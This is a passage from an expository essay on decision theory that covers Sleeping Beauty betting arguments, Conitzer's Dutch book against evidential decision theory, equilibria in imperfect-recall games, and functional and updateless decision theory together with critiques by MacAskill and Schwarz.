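With ten tails awakenings, an evidential thirder wrongly chooses Right whenever h is between 10t and 100t.

Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Bets alone then can't settle the Sleeping Beauty problem, because the answer they support depends on whether CDT or EDT is right. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) argues, in its defense of halfing, that CDT is not a suitable theory for the problem.

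Briggs sees one advantage in thirding that doesn't depend on these bets. Adding irrelevant information to Beauty's situation can change what she should believe about the coin under the Halfer Rule, but it doesn't change the thirder's answer. Irrelevant information also causes problems for evidential betting.

### Evidence about a different room

Conitzer's three-sided coin lands on Heads, Tails or Edge with probability 1/3 each. Beauty may wake in either of two situations she can tell apart, say a red room and a blue room. She wakes once in the red room after Heads and once in the blue room after Tails. After Edge she wakes once in each, with no memory of the other awakening. At each awakening, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 3 after Heads or Tails and nothing after Edge, and Right pays 2 after Edge and nothing otherwise.

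The game is additive, and judged beforehand Left is clearly better:

- always Left: 2/3 × 3 = 2
- always Right: 1/3 × (2 + 2) = 4/3

Suppose Beauty wakes in the red room. She can rule out Tails, and an evidential halfer gives Heads and Edge a probability of 1/2 each. The colours make no difference to the payments, so she takes her present choice as strong evidence of what she would do in the blue room. She calculates

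- Left: 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/2
- Right: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2

and chooses Right. She reasons in the same way in the blue room, so she averages 4/3 when she could have averaged 2.

If she presses Right in both rooms, she gains 4 after Edge but loses 3 after Heads or Tails. In the red room, she counts the gain she would make in the blue room after Edge but ignores the loss there after Tails, because she already knows that the coin didn't land Tails. In the blue room, she ignores the loss after Heads instead.

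Thirding doesn't help, because the red room appears at most once in each world, so a thirder has the same credences. Not counting anything she earns in the other room, a causal decision theorist with these credences values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1/2 × 2 = 1, so she chooses Left.

A halfer who treats her present awakening as a random draw from those that occur would give Heads 2/3 in the red room, and would choose Left. Conitzer prevents this by adding another awakening after Heads and after Tails, in a third kind of room where Beauty makes no choice. She now wakes twice whatever happens, so this method also gives Heads 1/2.

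Briggs's proof doesn't cover the example because it assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. In Conitzer's reconstruction of the proof, let c be what she expects to earn in a given world from bets she faces with other information. If accepting the present bet gives her no evidence about those other bets, c is the same whether she accepts or declines, so it cancels out when the two options are compared. Otherwise, c differs between the options and doesn't cancel.

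### Conitzer's Dutch book

The same bias can guarantee a loss. In another of Conitzer's examples, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and sees the colour of her room each time, but on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin lands on either "grey", which makes Tuesday's room grey, or "opposite", which makes it black if Monday's was white and white if Monday's was black.

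Beauty is offered one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes in a white or black room.

| Second coin | Bet on Sunday | Bet in each white or black room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24, once | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9, twice | −2 |

She accepts the Sunday bet, which is worth 1 on average. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four combinations of coin results are still possible, and each contains exactly one white awakening out of two, so halfers and thirders can agree that each has probability 1/3. The second coin landed on "opposite" in two of them.

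A causal decision theorist values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines it. An evidential decision theorist expects to do the same in a black room as in a white one, so she counts the win twice, values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and accepts. She also accepts in a black room, for the same reason, and loses 2 for certain.

She has excluded the world where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, the world where accepting in a black room would cost her 24. A policy of always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average when judged on Sunday.

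Like Hitchcock's bookie, this bookie needs no information that Beauty lacks, since she can see the colour of the room. She may accept his bets even if she knows his whole strategy in advance.

Conitzer notes that the Dutch book still works if her choice in one room makes her only 99 per cent confident of her choice in the other. A much weaker link is enough, since accepting in the white room only has to raise the probability that she accepts in the black room by more than 1/3. For EDT to help her in Three Awakenings, pressing Left had to raise the probability that her other presses were Left by more than 1/2. If she thinks her choices in the two rooms are linked that closely, she falls for the Dutch book.

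She could reply that, because the rooms differ in colour, her choice in one is not evidence of her choice in the other. Conitzer accepts that this might be true in some circumstances, for example if a brain examination had shown that separate parts of her brain make decisions in white rooms and in black ones. But the examination could also have shown that the colour doesn't affect her decisions, and the Dutch book only has to work in one such case. He also thinks we should assume by default that one choice is evidence of the other. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well.

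The problem doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces the two coloured awakenings with two psychological twins, White and Black, who want the same thing and share a bank account. The experimenters wake only White with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. When White wakes, she is 2/3 confident that Black is awake too and assumes that Black will bet as she does. She makes the same calculation and accepts. Conitzer is less sure that this shows the twins are irrational, although they have the same aim, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

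Conitzer calls the argument a serious blow to EDT. He doesn't think it applies directly when a choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a predictor's decision, so it doesn't refute evidential one-boxing. An evidentialist might restrict her theory to such cases, though Conitzer thinks it's unclear how to do so coherently.

### Changing a choice throughout an information set

An evidentialist can also keep the link between indistinguishable situations and give up the link between distinguishable ones. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* uses this narrower version of EDT and combines it with *generalised double halfing*, which extends the halfer's rule to decision trees of any shape. Let z be a complete history of the game and I the information set that the agent is in. Given her policy, her credence in z is

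P(z | I) = P(z) / P(I) if z passes through I at least once, and 0 otherwise

where P(I) is the probability that she reaches I at least once. Generalised thirding counts every visit to I instead. The "double" refers to halfers who remain at 1/2 not only on waking but also after learning that it is Monday.

Every trip takes the absentminded driver to at least one junction, so P(I) is 1. When he reaches a junction, he therefore gives each complete trip the same probability as he did in the bar. If he assumes that he continues with the same probability p at both junctions, he values a policy at 4p − 3p² and chooses p = 2/3. He still values the trip at 4/3, as he did in the bar. This removes the discrepancy that Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern noticed in the thirder's valuation.

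A similar calculation works for any information set *I*. The agent's choice in *I* can't change the probability that she reaches *I* at all, or the payoff from histories that never reach it. The choice with the highest evidential value therefore also maximizes the whole policy's *ex ante* payoff, with her choices in other information sets held fixed.

An *EDT equilibrium* is a policy that an agent can't improve by changing her choice at every visit to one information set. The test for a CDT equilibrium changes her choice at only a single visit. If a policeman is waiting for the driver at the first exit, always exiting is a CDT equilibrium, but it isn't an EDT equilibrium because the driver can escape by continuing at both junctions.

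*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* credits Oesterheld and Conitzer with proving in 2022 that the best policy is always an EDT equilibrium with generalised double halfing, and that every such equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium with generalised thirding. Both of the pairings that Briggs recommended therefore permit the best policy in every game of this kind.

The other two pairings can lead the driver to abandon his best policy. If he uses thirding and treats his present choice as evidence of later ones, he switches to continuing with probability 4/9. A causal driver who uses halfing switches to a probability of about 0.74.

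One can also avoid choosing a belief rule. Tewolde and colleagues measure the gain from a changed choice by its effect on the *ex ante* payoff, and use EDT or CDT only to determine whether the change extends to the agent's other decisions. They think this approach suits teams and AI agents better. The agent also needs no beliefs about where she is if she ends up somewhere her policy should never take her.

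### When the agent can tell the situations apart

If a game has only one information set, as Three Awakenings does, its EDT equilibria are exactly its best policies. With more than one, the agent can again settle on an equilibrium that is not a best policy.

The agent in the earlier example chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. She gets 2 for R and r, 1 for L and l, and 0 for a mismatch. She knows whether she is making the first or the second choice, so the two choices are in different information sets, and she visits each set only once. Changing a choice throughout its information set is then the same as changing it once, so the EDT and CDT equilibria coincide. L followed by l is an equilibrium under both theories.

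*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* explains that EDT equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria of a game in which each information set has its own player and all players receive the same payoff. EDT therefore coordinates the driver's choices at identical junctions, but agents in distinguishable situations still face the same coordination problem as two people playing the High-Low game.

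The paper also gives an example that combines both kinds of coordination. The agent first chooses L, C or R. If she chooses L, she faces the same choice again without knowing it. Later she chooses X or Y, without remembering how she got there. She gets 5 for L, then R, then X; 1 for R followed by Y; and nothing for any other sequence.

| Policy | *Ex ante* payoff | CDT equilibrium? | EDT equilibrium? |
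|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R by a fair coin toss, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |

Under the first policy, no single change can produce L followed by R, so a causal agent sees nothing to gain. An evidential agent sees that tossing a coin between L and R at both visits would give her a one-in-four chance of winning 5. But if her policy is R and then Y, she has to change her choices at both information sets to reach the best policy. Switching from Y to X doesn't help if she still always starts with R, and tossing the coin doesn't help if she still ends with Y.

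The first policy also shows why EDT equilibria are harder to check than CDT equilibria. For CDT, it is enough to try each fixed act in turn. That isn't enough for EDT, because neither L nor R by itself improves on C. The agent has to consider every way of randomising, and with a single information set this amounts to finding the best policy, which is NP-hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* concentrates on CDT equilibria because they are particularly well suited to optimisation algorithms.

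An evidentialist might want to coordinate her choices across distinguishable situations by treating a choice in one as evidence about her choices in the others. She could take picking R as a sign that she will also pick r, and would then compare 2 with 1. But the same assumption led Beauty to accept the losing bet in the white and black rooms. An evidentialist who gives it up chooses Left in the three-sided coin game and escapes the Dutch book, but she may end up with L and l. She also has to believe that her choice in a white room tells her nothing about what she would do in a black one, which Conitzer considers unreasonable when she has no reason to think the colour matters.

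## Functional decision theory and the choice of a whole policy

An evidentialist treats every correlation between her choices alike, whereas functional decision theory (FDT) considers only those that come from the agent's own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of that procedure wherever it runs and wherever someone predicts it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present FDT as solving counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

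### Fixing the output of a procedure

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but if both work properly, they must show the same answer. If both also happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, since repainting one would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the answers *subjunctive dependence*, and they think an agent's choice has the same link to her twin's choice or to a good prediction of that choice.

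An agent who follows FDT goes through these steps:

1. She draws up a model of the world, a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. One node stands for the output of her decision procedure, given the information she has.
2. She draws arrows from this node to her own act and to anything else that runs or models the procedure, such as a twin's act or a prediction.
3. For each possible output, she sets the node to that output, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest of the model alone.
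4. She compares the expected values and chooses the output with the highest one.

Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and "do" the operation of setting a node by hand. In slightly simplified notation, the theories then choose the act a that maximises

- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(Procedure(x) = a))

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, setting the procedure's output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99 per cent likely to be full, for an expected value of $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" makes that box only 1 per cent likely to be full, for an expected value of $11,000. The agent thinks that her act and the prediction both depend on what her procedure outputs, not that she sends a signal into the past.

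The formulas also treat observations differently. CDT uses the observation x to rule out possibilities. FDT uses x only to determine which node the agent sets, and she still counts what would happen in situations she can see she isn't in.

This matters in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. If she knows this about herself, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. Under FDT she compares the expected losses from the two outputs:

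- pay on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- keep the money: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

She therefore pays. A resolute chooser would pay too, but an agent who follows FDT doesn't need to have made a plan or to remember one.

### Beauty's procedure in Three Awakenings

In Three Awakenings, Beauty has the same information each time she wakes, so a single node determines all three presses. Setting it to Left is worth $200 and setting it to Right is worth $100, so she presses Left.

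If she can randomise, her procedure outputs the same probability of pressing Right on each of the three days, so she chooses the best policy, which is worth about $220.71.

In Shaw's Waking Game, an agent who follows functional decision theory doesn't need to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders, because she calculates the value of each option without changing the probability of heads when she wakes. She values Left at $250 and Right at $200, so she presses Left.

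Suppose Beauty's finger slips on 1 per cent of presses. If she follows evidential decision theory, she prefers Right once she notices that she intends to press it. If she follows FDT, she instead asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different intention. Intending Left at every awakening is worth $202.88 and intending Right at every awakening is worth $97.12, whatever intention she has noticed.

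### Good news that the agent can't bring about

EDT can also recommend paying for good news. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
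- The house has termites, and she won't pay.

Once she has the letter, paying is proof that she has no termites and refusing is proof that she has them. An evidentialist would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying doesn't remove any termites. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, agents who pay lose $10,990 on average and agents who refuse lose $10,000.

Under FDT, the agent refuses to pay because her decision procedure determines whether she receives a letter but not whether she has termites. CDT also recommends refusing. The evidentialist pays even if she knows in advance that she will, so knowing herself better doesn't help her.

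FDT also protects Beauty from Conitzer's Dutch book with white and black rooms. An evidentialist accepts the bet in a white room because she has ruled out the possibility in which she would lose by accepting in a black one. Under FDT she keeps that possibility in the calculation. If the same output determines her choice in both rooms, accepting changes her expected total by −3. If the outputs are separate, accepting only in white rooms changes it by 1/2 × 9 − 1/4 × 24 = −1.5. She declines either way, so she doesn't have to decide how closely her choices in the two rooms are linked.

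### Two copies with different labels

Wei Dai, who developed a closely related theory, found an example in which linking choices through a shared procedure isn't enough. A machine copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

Copy 1 wants to know what will happen if its procedure outputs A when given the label 1, and this depends on what the same procedure outputs when given the label 2.

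- Suppose that A for label 1 implies A for label 2. By symmetry, B implies B. Either answer then seems to earn nothing, although the copies could have earned $10 each.
- Suppose that A for label 1 implies B for label 2, and the reverse. Either answer then seems to earn $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and may also choose A, in which case they get nothing.

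The copies could succeed if they happened to start with suitable beliefs, for instance that label 2 always leads to B. But the method doesn't provide those beliefs.

Dai's solution was to have each copy put its label aside at first and compare complete rules for responding to labels.

| Answer to label 1 | Answer to label 2 | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
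| B | A | $10 |

Both copies first use the same method to select one of the two best rules, and each then looks up the answer for its own label. If they select the third row, copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B.

### From the first version of updateless decision theory to the second

Dai published his theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009, when Yudkowsky had not yet published the details of his own. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* distinguishes two versions. In UDT 1.0, an agent who observes x chooses the act a with the highest value of

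E(V | Procedure(x) = a)

calculated with the beliefs she had before observing x. In UDT 1.1, she first chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E(V | Procedure = π)

and then performs the act that π prescribes for x. The labelled copies are the reason for the change.

Another example, from LessWrong, involves no copy of the agent. Someone tosses a coin, shows her how it landed, and offers her $10 or $20. She gets nothing if her answer differs from the one she would have given had the coin landed the other way. Under UDT 1.0 she may ask for $10. If q is her probability that she would have asked for $20 had the coin landed the other way, asking for $20 is worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so she asks for $20 only if q is above 1/3. A causal decision theorist faced the same threshold in the earlier game of L or R followed by l or r. Under UDT 1.1 she compares whole policies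 and always asks for $20, and in the earlier game she chooses R and then r.

FDT as defined above fixes the output for one observation at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies. Their theory uses graphs like those in CDT, whereas Dai preferred to condition on the procedure's output, which is closer to EDT.

An agent that chooses a whole policy still has to account for the link between its choice and those of its copies. Two selfish twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both defect if each chose a whole policy while treating the other's as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein therefore describe policy selection and the link between copies as two separate insights behind UDT.

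### What policy choice assumes

The value of a policy depends on the point of view from which the agent judges it. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. But an agent who has seen tails gets nothing for her $100, and she pays only because of what she would have received after heads. If her initial probability for heads had been below 1/101, the policy would not have been worth adopting.

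Her advice therefore depends on which beliefs count as prior. These are easy to identify in Three Awakenings, because the experimenters state the rules on Sunday, but much harder to identify for someone who has been gathering evidence all her life. Meacham's cohesive decision theory has the same difficulty.

A policy can be judged by prior beliefs and still respond to evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. He objects that she should now choose hummus, whatever her prior beliefs favoured. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied that the best policy by her prior beliefs is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer.

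Agents also need a way to break ties. Suppose Beauty could see a calendar each time she woke in Three Awakenings. Pressing Right only on Monday, only on Tuesday or only on Wednesday would then tie as her best policies, each worth $300. If she followed the first policy on Monday, the second on Tuesday and the third on Wednesday, she would press Right three times and receive $100. She could prevent this by using the same tie-breaking rule every day, such as choosing the tied policy that comes first alphabetically.

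Comparing every policy takes a great deal of computing power. With two acts and 30 distinguishable situations, there are more than a billion fixed policies, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. Soares and Fallenstein give a version of UDT that searches for formal proofs about what each policy would achieve. It needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, so they intend it as a definition of a good choice rather than a practical method.

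Dai's solution also relies on the copies having the same program and the same goals. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A person who trusts the agent to predict her choice writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so it receives only $1 because it is good at predicting her.

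### Acts that the agent knows to be worse

MacAskill argues that FDT sometimes recommends an act that the agent knows is worse for her. In his example, she must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left only if a simulation of her took Right, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation.

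Under FDT she takes Left. With a policy of taking Left, she nearly always finds no bomb and pays nothing, while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. By this calculation, Left is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing $10²⁶. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill says that FDT violates a basic principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff.

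Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects on similar grounds to the advice functional decision theory (FDT) gives about blackmail. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a choice again. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who predicts very reliably would probably not have approached someone who refuses. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the person can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

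In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT led to having no children, the man would probably never have been born, because his father would have had none. He would rather exist in misery than not exist, so under FDT he has children.

Demski replied to MacAskill that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. If the bomb problem includes a predictor with a tiny error rate, it also includes the many cases in which an agent who would take Left finds no bomb, and one should judge a policy across all the cases. A reader of Schwarz's post made a similar point about blackmail. People who would refuse to pay never face the demand if the predictor is perfect, and rarely face it if the predictor is very good.

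Schwarz answered that his cases are possible because he had meant fallible predictors. He accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He would compare how well agents do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. He also saw no statistical sense in which FDT does better in the case of the father and son.

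The bomb case also depends on whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left, a detail that MacAskill leaves open and another reader asked about. If it does not, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. An agent who sees the bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and FDT also recommends paying the $100. MacAskill's objection applies only if the simulated agent sees a bomb.

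In that version, the agent can't easily tell whether she is the simulation. The LessWrong writer dxu argued against Schwarz that the person facing the blackmailer could be a merely hypothetical version of the agent. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The exchange continued in June 2026, when a critic stipulated that the simulation isn't conscious and the agent is. A defender answered that if the agent could notice this difference and act on it, the simulation would no longer predict her well.

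Guaranteed Payoffs is less secure than the bomb case makes it look. Suppose Beauty is certain that she presses Left on the other two days of Three Awakenings, and treats those presses as part of the state of the world, as CDT does. She then knows that Right would pay her $300 and Left $200, so by the principle she should press Right. The same is true on each of the three days, and if she follows the principle every time she ends up with $100. One could defend the principle by denying that her other presses are part of the state of the world, but a causal decision theorist can't easily do this.

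### Whether FDT gets better results

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. MacAskill objects that this claim is ambiguous. If it means that FDT is the best procedure for an agent to use throughout her life, then whether it is true depends on her surroundings, since FDT would serve her badly in a world where people who followed it were burned at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares would call such a world unfair because it punishes agents for how they decide rather than what they do. MacAskill replies that they haven't defined the class of fair problems, and Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends on something outside her control.

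Demski makes the more exact claim that UDT gets the highest expected value according to the agent's own prior beliefs. This is correct for a single agent in a game with known rules, but it follows almost directly from the definition of UDT. A causal decision theorist can accept the claim and still deny that an agent already in the middle of the game should choose by that measure.

Both critics think one can keep the benefits of FDT without adopting it. MacAskill would judge acts and characters separately by their causal effects, so defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Schwarz would change what agents care about. Under CDT, a twin who cares as much about the other twin as about herself cooperates, and a proud person refuses to pay a blackmailer.

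Schwarz's proposal works for those cases but doesn't help Beauty, because her selves already care about the same total. MacAskill's proposal would let her say on Sunday that she should be someone who presses Left. But unless being that sort of person affects what she does on waking, she still presses Right.

### Which processes run the same procedure

FDT requires the agent to know which other events depend on her procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. The two compute different things if the sign means the same in both countries, but they compute the same thing in different notation if it has the opposite meaning abroad. Neither machine physically changes between these cases, so whether they run the same procedure seems to depend on how people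 interpret them.

In the June 2026 exchange, a defender replied that the other machine's notation makes no difference to the agent. She can assume that her own procedure outputs a certain act and work out what follows about the other machine. This seems a good answer when she knows both programs and can deduce one output from the other. It is less helpful with a human twin who thinks similarly but not identically.

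Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The calculation is easy given the 80 per cent figure and the fact that it reflects the agent's procedure, but Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for finding such links in a detailed description of the world.

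Many predictors also have no model of the agent's reasoning. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases its prediction only on where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, FDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Demski suggested that defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks they would lose much of their reason for adopting FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He adds that one could change a simple physical process step by step into a reasoning predictor, and that FDT's recommendation would have to change at some arbitrary point.

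### Supposing that a procedure gives another output

Even when the agent knows that a twin runs her procedure, she has to consider what would happen if the procedure gave an output that it doesn't give. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, this supposition is impossible, like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Schwarz points out that mathematicians who start from a false assumption accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, taking both boxes would lead to every outcome, including an empty box, a full box and a box containing a round square.

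This is a practical worry for the proof-searching version of UDT. Suppose it evaluates a program that always outputs Low, where High would earn 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The program never outputs Medium, and anything follows from a falsehood, so one can prove that if the program outputs Medium, it earns 3. The search may therefore pick Medium as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein report a proof that this can't happen when the algorithm evaluates itself. If it proved that it wouldn't adopt a policy, it would adopt that policy, which is a contradiction. They still doubt that logical implication is the right way to describe what would happen if an agent chose differently.

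Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out these dependences, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and ordinary people can think about how others predict them. The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician doesn't yet know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent who has worked out what FDT recommends must still consider what would follow if it recommended something else, which she knows it doesn't.

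Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which is at least possible. But critics argued in 2026 that if she considers what she would *expect* on learning this, functional decision theory becomes a form of EDT and has the same problems with mere correlations. Defenders replied that causal decision theorists haven't fully explained what it means to intervene on an act either. That is true, but a causal decision theorist usually has to imagine only a different act, not different mathematics.

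These objections have much less force against policy choice in games like Three Awakenings. Beauty can calculate each policy's payoff from the rules without supposing anything impossible. Demski likewise says that UDT makes perfect sense for a single player in a game with stated rules, though not yet for several players or for agents who are uncertain about mathematics. The cases of the twins and Newcomb's predictor are harder because someone must first establish how the twin's or predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's procedure.

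In July 2026, one proposal for ending the stalemate was to treat FDT and UDT as theories of commitment. Their defenders could claim to describe the policy an agent should want to have committed to, and causal decision theorists could keep their account of the best act once she is in the situation. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be satisfied with this division, because they hold that an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act, even if she never made the commitment.
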